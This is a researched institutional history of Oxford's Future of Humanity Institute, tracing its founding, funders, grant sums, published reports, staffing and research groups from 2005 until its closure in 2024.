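# The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024: its history, funding and research structure

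## Founding and the James Martin money, 2005–2014

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. Its founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, was its only director. Its members studied what they called big-picture questions for humanity, chiefly existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They also studied the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the ethics of enhancing humans with technology, and how to reason with very little evidence. They included philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. They had no teaching duties, and their temporary contracts tended to last as long as the grants that funded them.

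### The School, the Faculty and Littlegate House

FHI's money and its administration came from different parts of Oxford. Its first funding came from the Oxford Martin School, which in 2005 was called the James Martin 21st Century School. The School is mainly a funding body that pays for teams from across the university to work on global problems. In *Ideas into Action*, a report on the School's first ten years, its director Ian Goldin described it as a "kickstarter" for experimental research, and counted it a success that many of its programmes had become independently funded institutes. Grant holders could therefore expect to look for other funders later.

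The Faculty of Philosophy housed FHI administratively, running its appointments and holding the account through which its grants passed. The heading of one job advertisement, for a *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, named the Faculty, FHI and the School. The post paid between £29,249 and £39,257 a year and lasted one year full-time or two years part-time.

The institute had its rooms in Littlegate House, which Anders Sandberg (2024) remembers in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* as a labyrinthine office building full of small university centres. FHI shared the offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, and for a long time developed inside and alongside it. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, wrote this final report as the institute's epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

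The Faculty's most important power was over hiring. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that this limited FHI to researchers whose work the panels could understand. The same power later let the Faculty freeze FHI's hiring in 2020. In the early years it was at most a nuisance, because FHI had hardly any money for hiring.

### Martin's gift and the date of the founding

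James Martin had made his fortune in information technology before becoming a futurist, and had written more than a hundred books. In 2005 he gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, which the university used to set up the School. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how a little of this money reached Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, who had already come across Martin. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin meant to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped that this could include his own subjects, and made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

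The approach through the development office is better supported than the story FHI's staff used to tell, in which the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner and Martin came away captivated. Ough reports that story as lore. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013.

Bostrom received a seed grant, enough to support a few people for three years. Martin also spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and followed its research. The School's terms were loose. FHI was to look ahead for long-term, overarching issues while the School's other institutes took narrower ones, and Goldin expected every group to be able to answer the question "so what?" by showing how its research could lead to change.

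Accounts of when FHI began differ by some months. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives June 2005, which is actually the month the School opened. The institute's website was up by 13 October 2005, the date of the earliest archived copy, and FHI's first report on its achievements counts from November. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study on the influence of Bostrom's research, dates his directorship from 2006 in one passage and from 2005 in another. Bostrom's *CV* gives 2005, which is right, since the institute came into being with the School and the October and November dates also fall in that year. The 2006 date probably reflects when the staff arrived. A panel from the Faculty interviewed Sandberg in July 2005, but he did not start work until the following January.

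### Three researchers and the bills

The new Future of Humanity Institute announced four research programmes in its first web notice. Two concerned human enhancement, covering how to improve people's thinking, health, mood and lifespan, and how the public and ethicists should view it. The third was on global catastrophic risks. AI appeared only in the fourth, on future technologies, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing.

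The staff for this work are usually counted as Bostrom and three salaried researchers. One was Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist from Stockholm. Rice also lists Rebecca Roache, who joined in 2006 to study the ethics of enhancement, and Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel, who both joined that December. That makes four researchers, so the usual count must either refer to a different time or exclude someone whose salary came from elsewhere.

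The first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It dealt with the ethics and social impact of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre jointly handled the part on cognitive enhancement, the use of technology to improve how people think. Sandberg acknowledges that the group would produce the "deliverables" the grant required while protecting space for the questions it actually cared about.

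Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute's handful of members produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. But Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have done more to satisfy grants than to serve the institute's purpose, and recalls that members might have to take up less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Papers also had to look like philosophy or another recognised subject to the academics around the institute.

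In June 2011, readers of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality that had grown out of a blog FHI once supported, argued over whether a donor worried about AI should give to FHI, given how much of its output was about other things. In a reply that Sandberg later reproduced, a member of FHI attributed the range of topics to a lack of unrestricted funding, which the recipient may spend as it judges best. Without enough of it from private philanthropists, the member wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which brought less relevant work with them. The member added that it would be a pity if philanthropists then withheld money because of that work. Rice records that in November 2012 another LessWrong post discussed FHI's "room for more funding", donors' term for how much more money a charity could put to good use.

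*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives evidence that the funding shortage was real and that FHI lost people because of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran much of FHI's daily business and was planning its longer-term development with Bostrom, said that FHI had advertised a post about a year and a half earlier and found four highly qualified applicants it would have liked to hire, but could pay for only one. It hired another a year later, and a third had gone to a different project within months. Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI when he wrote these notes, and he says that he may have asked easy questions. He also believed that he had been one of the people FHI wanted and could not afford. Still, the figures in the notes agree well with those in other documents, as shown below.

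### The turn towards AI

By 2010 FHI's enhancement work was ending. Interest in the subject was still strong inside and outside universities, but FHI's members had come to think it would matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it displaced the rest. The book became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Attendees were already passing round an early manuscript in January 2011 at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference, the institute's first conference explicitly devoted to AI.

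The School again provided the money for the new direction. In 2009 Martin had promised it a further $50 million if other donors matched the sum, and they did. The Oxford Martin School's announcement *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (August 2010) reported the approval of a programme on the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks, with Bostrom as director. This programme, called the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, or FutureTech, started work in September 2011. Sandberg also calls it the Future of Technology programme. It was formally separate from FHI but operated from the same premises, and LessWrong's notice, *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, called it "roughly a spin-off of FHI".

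Hiring changed quickly. Stuart Armstrong joined FHI as a research fellow in the month FutureTech opened, and Daniel Dewey followed in 2012. Sandberg describes both as technical AI safety researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended. Early in 2012 Ó hÉigeartaigh placed an advertisement, *Oxford – Postdoc Research Fellowship*, for someone with a background in computer science, mathematics or philosophy to study the long-term future of machine intelligence. The job did not involve building AI. It was still based at the address of the School and the Faculty of Philosophy, Littlegate House.

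Dewey had more freedom than most of his colleagues because, by 2014, a gift from the philanthropist Alexander Tamas was paying for his fellowship. Beckstead notes that Dewey and Bostrom were the only two people at FHI who could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The others also had a good deal of latitude, but they faced "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders.

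FutureTech also produced work on subjects other than AI risk. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used it to estimate the share of jobs that computers might take over, and their figure of 47% has been widely repeated. That research later moved to other programmes of the School.

### What Amlin bought

The other large project of these years was further from FHI's interests. Bostrom had advised the insurer Amlin in 2010, and the University of Oxford says this advice led Amlin to put £900,000 towards a joint project. Insurers everywhere manage risk with the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, such as storms and earthquakes. If a shared model is wrong, all the firms that use it err in the same direction, which could bring down a market. Amlin wanted to know how serious this danger was.

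The Oxford Martin School's 30 May announcement, *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013), describes a three-year project under Bostrom's direction, with three full-time researchers and a project leader. Amlin's £900,000 works out at £75,000 a year for each of the four. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the full cost of a researcher at FHI, including travel, conferences and a share of the administration, at about £77,000 a year. Amlin therefore paid close to what its project cost, and FHI can have had little left over for other uses.

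The work led to a conference in February 2014 and a white paper in November 2015. The Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) describes the white paper as the joint product of some 30 academics and people from the industry. The work also produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg calls the work useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". As far as he knows, it was Oxford philosophy's first collaboration with industry. FHI later handed the subject to another Oxford institute.

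### Adding up the sums

In a note to the final report Sandberg lists where FHI's money came from before its large grants.

| Source | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, grant to FHI and extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, through FutureTech | £1.2m | 2012–2014 |
| A private donor, as a supplement to FutureTech | £225,000 | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
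| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |

He then gives the shares for 2005–2016 as 60% from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The School's two grants come to £2.5m. His wording leaves unclear whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. If it does, total funding is £4.16m and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. If it doesn't, the total is about £4.39m and the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%. Both sets match his figures to the nearest 10%.

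The 60/20/20 split is given for 2005–2016 but omits several grants from that period. One is the European Union's money for ENHANCE, for which Sandberg gives no sum. Another is a Leverhulme Trust grant for work on population ethics, won by the spring of 2014. The split also omits two grants from 2015 that Sandberg reports separately, $1.8m to FHI's researchers from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, and €2m from the European Research Council. At the exchange rates of the time, those two come to about £2.6m, slightly more than the School gave in all. FHI may have spent most of that money after 2016, which would be a fair reason to leave it out. The split is best read as a description of FHI's funding up to about 2014, excluding its public and foundation grants.

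The Oxford Martin School states in *The Future of Humanity Institute* that its direct funding ended in 2012, while the table shows School money arriving until 2014. Both are correct. The grant to FHI itself ended in 2012, but FutureTech, a School programme with its own grant, was by then funding much of the institute. The sources disagree on how long the FutureTech grant lasted. Sandberg gives 2012–2014, while the Oxford Martin School gives 2011–2015 in *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*.

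Ó hÉigeartaigh's figures favour the School's dates. In April 2014 FHI and FutureTech together had a budget of about £700,000 a year. More than 80% of it came from two large projects, one due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, which can only be FutureTech and Amlin. FutureTech's £1.2m over the four years from September 2011 is £300,000 a year, and Amlin's £0.9m over three years is also £300,000 a year. Together that is £600,000, or 86% of the budget. Over three years, FutureTech's money would have come to £400,000 a year, and the two projects would have covered the entire budget, leaving no room for the Tamas gift or any other.

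Martin's first grant, £1.3m over six or seven years, came to around £200,000 a year. In 2014 a researcher cost £55,000 for salary, pension, national insurance, rent and bare essentials, including an £8,000 university charge for services. At that rate, the grant would pay for three or four people, which was the size of FHI.

By April 2014 FHI employed twelve people: nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. Growth had not made it much more financially secure. Its reserves and other available money came to about £100,000, enough for about seven weeks of spending, and it had recently drawn them down to keep two researchers employed between grants. It had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016. More urgently, the FutureTech programme, which paid for Bostrom's salary, conferences, visitors and the website, would end in August 2015. According to Beckstead's notes, FHI had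 not yet secured a replacement.

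## The 2015 grants and the 2016 annual review

FHI found new funders just as FutureTech's grant was about to run out. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced grants to FHI's researchers. FLI expected most of the funded projects to start by September. On 25 August Bostrom's €2m award from the European Research Council became public, and in December FHI won a share of a £10m grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Sandberg dates the rise in FHI's funding to the success of *Superintelligence*.

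### Elon Musk's $10 million

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave his money to FLI, not FHI. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, where Bostrom spoke, and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it. Musk said he agreed with them and promised FLI $10m for such research.

FLI, an all-volunteer organisation, ran a competition to distribute the money. It set aside $6m of Musk's gift for this round and invited proposals for projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres on policy and forecasting. It received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that had made AI risk one of its priorities that March, read them alongside FLI and concluded that $6m would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1m more. Its staff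 sat in on the review panel's last meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest. That brought the round to about $7.2m. FLI named 37 winning teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched* and kept Musk's remaining $4m for later.

The largest grant, $1.5m, was for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence" under Bostrom. FHI was to run it jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to start. Oxford announced the grant as £1m, which is roughly the same sum, since $1.5m was worth £960,000 at about $1.56 to the pound.

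Accounts differ on who paid for the centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) credits Musk alone in its headline but also names Open Philanthropy in its text. Open Philanthropy describes its grant as a contribution to the whole round and does not assign it to particular projects. Its entire contribution was $314,000 less than the centre's $1.5m grant, so at least that much must have come from Musk.

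Musk's share was probably much larger than that. He required FLI to spend exactly $2m of his gift in each of three years, which made it awkward to use for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's money let FLI fund projects of one or two years. A new research centre looks more like a three-year commitment, though nobody seems to have published the split between the two donors.

FLI planned to fund each team for up to three years and asked for an annual progress report. It allowed no more than 15% for overheads, the general costs that a university charges to a grant. FHI could probably meet that limit, since in 2014 the university's service charge had been just under 15% of a researcher's basic cost.

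Some of the people organising and funding the competition also had ties to FHI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had helped to create Open Philanthropy, disclosed such ties in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Daniel Dewey, still a research fellow at FHI, was "highly involved" in administering the competition and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts. Nick Beckstead had left FHI for GiveWell, but he remained an FHI research associate and took part in decisions about the $1.186m. Five of the applicants were or had been FHI employees or associates. These ties are not evidence that the panel favoured FHI. Open Philanthropy thought that the panel had judged consistently on quality, but it had too many ties of its own to be a disinterested judge of this.

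### What FHI received and what it bought

Sandberg puts the total awarded to FHI researchers in this round at $1.8m, $300,000 more than the centre's grant. Two smaller awards make up the difference, and the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) lists their recipients. Owen Cotton-Barratt was to study which AI safety projects should be funded first, given how uncertain the arrival date of advanced AI was. Owain Evans was to develop programs that infer what people want from their choices, even when those choices are inconsistent or mistaken. The $1.8m includes the centre's whole grant, so FHI itself had that amount minus whatever went to Cambridge.

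FHI renamed the centre the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The university predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. FHI was already advertising for computer scientists, machine learning researchers and policy analysts. Miles Brundage joined in 2016 as the centre's policy research fellow. In February 2017 he co-chaired its workshop on the misuse of AI, which more than 30 experts attended. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely noticed report that FHI wrote with the Cambridge centre, OpenAI and others.

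### The European grant

The European Research Council, which funds research on behalf of the European Union, awarded Bostrom €2m for a project called UnPrEDICT. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) gives the full name as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats". CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, has "Environmental" in place of "Ethical".

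Bostrom wanted to supplement or replace the precautionary principle. In its usual form, the principle is that society should hold back from a technology that might do grave harm until science has resolved the doubts. Bostrom objected that the research needed to resolve them can also be dangerous. For example, some experiments make a virus more infectious to learn how it might spread. He also objected that the principle does not account for moral uncertainty. Many decisions depend less on the remaining scientific questions than on ethical ones, such as how much people today owe to future generations.

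The project had three work packages. One, on moral uncertainty, was to draw on voting theory to reach decisions when people do not know which ethical view is right. Another dealt with ignorance about facts, including errors in models, information hazards (true information that could do harm if it spread) and "anthropic shadow". Anthropic shadow is a bias that arises because people can only look back on a history they survived, so the record of past disasters may make a risk look smaller than it is. The third was to turn the theory into practical rules by applying it to geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), biotechnology that could serve peaceful or hostile ends, and machine intelligence.

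FHI later replaced one of the three case studies, geoengineering, with information hazards. The change appears in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers April 2020 to March 2021. FHI gave no reason there, but changes in its staff may explain the switch. Piers Millett, its first specialist in biotechnology policy, arrived in 2016, and in 2018 he, Sandberg and three co-authors published a paper on information hazards in biotechnology. Sebastian Farquhar, who had been working on geoengineering policy with the Finnish government, left in 2017 to do a doctorate.

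The periodic report is weak evidence of what the project did in its last year, because FHI must have written much of it beforehand. It describes a workshop in mid-2020 as upcoming and lists Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, as a future output, though the book came out in March 2020. FHI also promised a conference on information hazards and a computer model for testing how different rules for decisions about new technology would affect society.

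The list of 14 publications in CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* is a better guide to the results. Five are about AI, three about biological risk, three about extinction or other catastrophes, two about decision-making and rational belief, and one about moral enhancement. None of the titles mentions geoengineering or the computer model, and none offers a general replacement for the precautionary principle. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) comes closest. He argues that some future level of technology may devastate civilisation by default unless the world learns to coordinate. FHI told the research council that the paper gave a new framework for many plausible but uncertain risks.

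The range of subjects suggests that FHI could use the European money for much of the work it wanted to do anyway. Although the UnPrEDICT grant was formally for a named project, the funder's requirements largely matched FHI's interests, unlike with ENHANCE.

### FHI's part of the £10 million from Leverhulme

The £10 million Leverhulme grant was the largest of these awards and the one from which FHI took the smallest proportion. It funded the creation of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a partnership of Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, based in Cambridge. FHI was one partner at Oxford. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom expected the money to let FHI "significantly further scale up" its own research. FHI later wrote only that it had won "part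 of a grant", without giving a sum, so the £10 million cannot be counted as FHI's income. The award is separate from the Leverhulme grant for population ethics that FHI had won by 2014.

### How FHI reported its work

To learn what such grants had achieved, donors relied largely on what FHI chose to publish, and FHI published irregularly. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* includes most of FHI's periodic reports. The quarterly updates in the last row come from FHI's own website.

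| Report | Published | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bimonthly Progress Reports 1–3 | April, July and October 2006 | the preceding months |
| Progress Report 4 | April 2007 | early 2007 |
| Achievements Report | July 2007 | November 2005 – July 2007 |
| Annual Report | probably September 2009 | October 2008 – September 2009 |
| Achievements Report | probably 2010 | 2008–2010 |
| *FHI in 2014* (a brief overview) | January 2015 | 2014 |
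| *Annual Review 2016* | January 2017 | 2016 |
| Quarterly updates | 2017 and early 2018 | each quarter of 2017 |

The "bimonthly" reports came out every three months, and FHI dropped the word from the title of the fourth. In the first, Bostrom described the institute's research agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that FHI chose questions where it could make progress and where new insight would most help humanity navigate its future.

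In its early years, FHI presented itself to the School and the university largely by counting its output, as its 2007 achievements report illustrates. Besides 88 published papers, articles, chapters and books, the report listed 32 journal papers in preparation and 20 reprints and translations, which raised the total by nearly 60%, to 140. The count is good evidence that a handful of people worked hard, but it does not separate the work FHI thought important from the work it did to satisfy grants.

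In its early reports, FHI recorded gifts from three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation in 2008–2009, and about ten private donations over 2008–2010. According to Rice, the 2008–2009 annual report included financial statements.

FHI then stopped publishing full reports for about six years, partly because it was short of administrators. Rice quotes a notice saying that Ó hÉigeartaigh was working overtime to cover for a missing staff member but hoped to release a new achievements report within a few months. Rice could find no such report. The gap covered all of FutureTech, most of the Amlin project and the publication of *Superintelligence*, so Beckstead's notes of a single conversation are especially useful for those years.

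### The 2016 review

In its *Annual Review 2016*, the Future of Humanity Institute divided its research into macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. Macrostrategy meant research on which present choices most affect humanity's long-term future, and AI strategy covered the politics and policy of advanced AI. Human enhancement, the subject of half the original programmes, was no longer listed, and two of the four areas were now about AI.

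FHI's technical AI safety researchers now met every week with colleagues from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and held monthly seminars with them, alternating between Oxford and London. Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans both held fellowships named after Alexander Tamas, whose gift had earlier paid for Dewey's fellowship.

FHI wrote that it had grown by a third, to around 24 people, which implies about 18 a year before. The count includes research associates as well as research and support staff, so it is not comparable with the twelve employees of April 2014. The review lists four associates: Robin Hanson, Allan Dafoe of Yale University, Katja Grace, and Jan Leike, who had moved to DeepMind. If FHI counted all four, at most about 20 people were working at the institute itself.

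The named arrivals and departures do not quite add up to the growth. FHI hired seven people in 2016:

- Millett, Brundage and Leike as researchers
- Carrick Flynn as research project manager
- Kathryn Mecrow as administrative officer
- the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, to set up a separate Oxford institute for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good

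The review listed three departures: Feng Zhou, Cecilia Tilli and Ben Levinstein. With seven arrivals, that gives a net gain of four, but growth from 18 to 24 is a gain of six. New associates and temporary staff may make up the difference. The list may also be incomplete, since it omits Simon Beard, who according to Rice worked on FHI's population ethics project only until 2016.

FHI also drew on people it did not employ. Flynn and Dafoe set up a Global Politics of AI Research Group with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, which made it larger than the institute.

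FHI gave only one total in the passage on fundraising, £1.4m in "new pledged funding", and did not break it down. In the same paragraph, it mentioned the Leverhulme share and an offer from the donor Luke Ding to pay MacAskill's full salary for five years. Ding would also pay Greaves for four years from mid-2017 if FHI could not find the money elsewhere. If the £1.4m includes Ding's offer, part of it was for people whom FHI had hired to found a different institute. FHI expected to spend about £1.3m in 2017, so the pledges, if paid in full, would have covered only about thirteen months.

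The 2016 review shows who worked at FHI, what they published and whom they met. It also partly traces the outcome of one piece of advice. Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in spring 2016, and the committee referred to it in October when it recommended a standing commission on AI. In January 2017 the government announced that it would create one. For most of the other contacts, which ranged from the Bank of England to the carmaker Audi, FHI recorded only that a talk or meeting had taken place. It also reported around 2,500 media mentions.

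The review left out a good deal. FHI published no accounts with it, so readers cannot tell from it what the institute received, spent or had in reserve. It did not mention FLI or the European Research Council, FHI's two large new funders of the year before. It also left out Amlin, even though that project had been due to end in April and Zhou, one of the three people who left, had worked on it. FHI described no failed projects, rejected grant applications or posts it could not fill. It presented some unfinished work as progress, though several of its promises about this work were sound. The review described Evans's online textbook as "nearing completion", for example, and it came out in April 2017.

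### Plans for 2017 and the quarterly updates

FHI planned to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus" in 2017. It wanted to recruit a leading specialist in international relations from a top US university, study scenarios in which AI arrives unexpectedly soon, and expand its offices in Littlegate House. It also hoped to become better at communicating its ideas and getting others to apply them.

The quarterly updates show that FHI carried out most of these plans. The update for the first quarter (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) reported that Bostrom had begun work on short timelines to advanced AI. By the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), FHI had secured 50% more office space, to share with the proposed institute for effective altruism, and had hired a web officer. The specialist was evidently Dafoe, who took a year's leave from Yale to work with FHI.

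FHI found it harder to keep administrators. In the review it had said that paying more attention to operations had made it a "smoother-running organisation", but within months Mecrow left for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. In its third-quarter update, FHI announced that Kyle Scott and Niel Bowerman were also leaving, and described both as core to its operations over several years (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). Bowerman had been the contact for donors.

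The first two updates also give more financial detail than the review. After a large grant from Open Philanthropy early in 2017, FHI calculated that its funds and pledges would last until early 2020, even with three new hires. At £1.3m a year, that implies nearly £4m in hand or promised, whereas in April 2014 FHI had held enough for seven weeks. But FHI dropped the funding section from the third-quarter update, and its shorter bulletin on the last quarter (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018) also gave no financial figures.

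FHI appears to have published no annual review after the one for 2016. Rice's timeline, which is meant to include every annual review, runs to the closure in 2024 and lists none after that one. GovAI, FHI's research group on the politics and policy of AI, produced an annual report for 2018, but it covers only that group.

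## Open Philanthropy's grants, the research groups and the shared office

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, lists eight direct grants to FHI. The large grant of early 2017 was the second. The eight add up to $20.4m, or about £16m at the exchange rates of the time, which is more than six times what the Oxford Martin School gave.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity |
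| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support, for reserves and junior staff |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | New doctoral positions |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | New members of the Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Programmes for early-career researchers, over two years |
| August 2021 | $30,000 | A survey of economists about future growth |
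| August 2021 or later | $400,000 | Administration and operations |

The date of the survey grant comes from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy lists its grants from newest to oldest and puts the administration grant above the survey grant, so the administration grant must date from August 2021 or later.

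The table gives the sums that Open Philanthropy committed. The recommended amount could be higher, because a recommendation might be a ceiling, with part of the money held back until FHI met a condition. FHI could also spend less than the committed sum, because money for salaries went unused when it could not fill the posts. The recommended, committed and spent amounts differ most for the 2018 award.

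### A year's money in reserve

The 2017 grant was for £1,620,452. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to put £1m of it into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m. FHI was then spending about £1m a year, so this would raise its reserves from four months of spending to sixteen. At the £1.3m budgeted for 2017, they would last about a year.

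The reserve was useful because most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which arrived in irregular lumps. With enough money for a year, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application. It could also promise to keep paying people between grants, which had strained its savings in 2014.

The other £620,452 was for new junior staff. In 2014 each FHI researcher cost between £55,000 and £77,000 a year, so at that rate the money would have paid for eight to eleven years of one person's work.

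Nick Beckstead, the former FHI fellow, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. His case for it began with Bostrom, whom he thought particularly original on AI and global catastrophic risks. He considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output, and he saw a key potential benefit of the grant in the work it might help Bostrom add. He also credited FHI's researchers with breadth, philosophical sophistication and values close to those of effective altruism. FHI was working with DeepMind on technical safety. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI, and FHI could use the money immediately.

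Open Philanthropy had several reservations about FHI. Junior researchers received little attention from a senior scientist, and Open Philanthropy thought that more guidance might help them choose better projects or carry them out better. Bostrom himself had produced a substantial share of FHI's most influential work. Because he already had funding and gave junior staff little guidance, additional funding might achieve much less than earlier funding. FHI also had little experience of policy work, and its knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", which could reduce its credibility or lead it to miss important points.

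These reservations weaken the main argument for the grant. If Bostrom's work was the best thing about FHI and he already had the money for it, hiring junior staff would not obviously produce more work like his. Reserves could still help him by sparing him some fundraising, but Open Philanthropy did not say this explicitly. It accepted that he deliberately spent little time on supervision and that this was perhaps reasonable.

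Beckstead knew FHI well and was hardly neutral, and FHI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication. It is still the fullest assessment that Open Philanthropy published with any of the eight grants, though it covers only the first two, which make up about a tenth of the money. Open Philanthropy explained the much larger 2018 award in a few sentences.

### The 2018 award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. That is about £4.5m a year, more than three times FHI's 2017 budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity researchers and for GovAI.

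Open Philanthropy committed $12,250,810 of this (between £9m and £10m). The remainder, about £4m, depended on "successful hiring". Open Philanthropy revised the figures five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Good Ventures published an earlier version of the same text, with a ceiling of £13,328,434 and a commitment of about $12.07m.

Sandberg puts the award at £13.3m and says the donation behind it was the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history at the time. His figure matches the earlier maximum, so it includes money that FHI would receive only if it made the hires. FHI left a large part of the award unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

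The condition was reasonable for a funder that did not want to pay for empty posts. But because the Faculty ran FHI's appointments, the condition also gave the Faculty indirect influence over how much money FHI received.

Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy's funding "generous and unrestricted", but only the 2017 grant was strictly unrestricted. The others were for named fields, programmes or, in Millett's case, a named person. These restrictions probably made little difference to FHI, since it had already chosen the fields and the programmes were its own. It no longer had to seek academic grants for less relevant work.

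### The research groups

FHI grew without a central plan. Sandberg writes that people could now set up their own subgroups and run them with wide autonomy. One subgroup worked on population ethics. Later, Robert Long led a programme on digital minds, which studied how people should treat AI systems that turn out to be sentient, and Sandberg started one on what civilisations might eventually achieve. Open Philanthropy spent the most on expanding groups that did more practical work.

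The largest research group was GovAI, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to Oxford in 2017 to establish. GovAI dates its founding to 2018, when the Governance of AI Program became the Centre for the Governance of AI. It lists as its predecessors the 2017 programme and Dafoe's research group at Yale, which began in 2016. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant helped pay for the programme, and the 2018 award enlarged it.

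GovAI left FHI in 2021, in June according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty administration's bureaucratic restrictions. But GovAI said at the time that it left because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role, which Oxford would not let him hold alongside his Oxford post. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so it chose to become an independent non-profit.

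The two accounts are compatible. GovAI said that it had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because the administrative burden would be much lower, and that most of its members already worked outside Oxford. Dafoe's job offer decided the timing, and Oxford's bureaucracy made leaving more attractive. GovAI had some reason to be tactful, since several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Sandberg, writing after the closure, had no such reason.

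GovAI separated from FHI gradually. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, gave $177,000 to help set up the non-profit (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). The grant went towards legal costs, the first two hires and three months' salary for Markus Anderljung, who was organising the move. FHI kept an AI governance team under Ben Garfinkel. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was its acting director while still a research fellow at FHI, and Toby Ord of FHI sat on its advisory board. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI nearly $3m by July 2022, separately from its grants to FHI.

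FHI's biosecurity team began with Millett. Open Philanthropy had considered the lack of a biosecurity specialist a key gap in FHI's staff, and paid £88,922 towards hiring him. The team dealt with policymakers and law enforcement as well as academics. In December 2017, Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented FHI at a meeting in Geneva on the treaty that bans biological weapons. Early in 2020, the team noticed the coronavirus outbreak and told its FHI colleagues to get ready to work from home.

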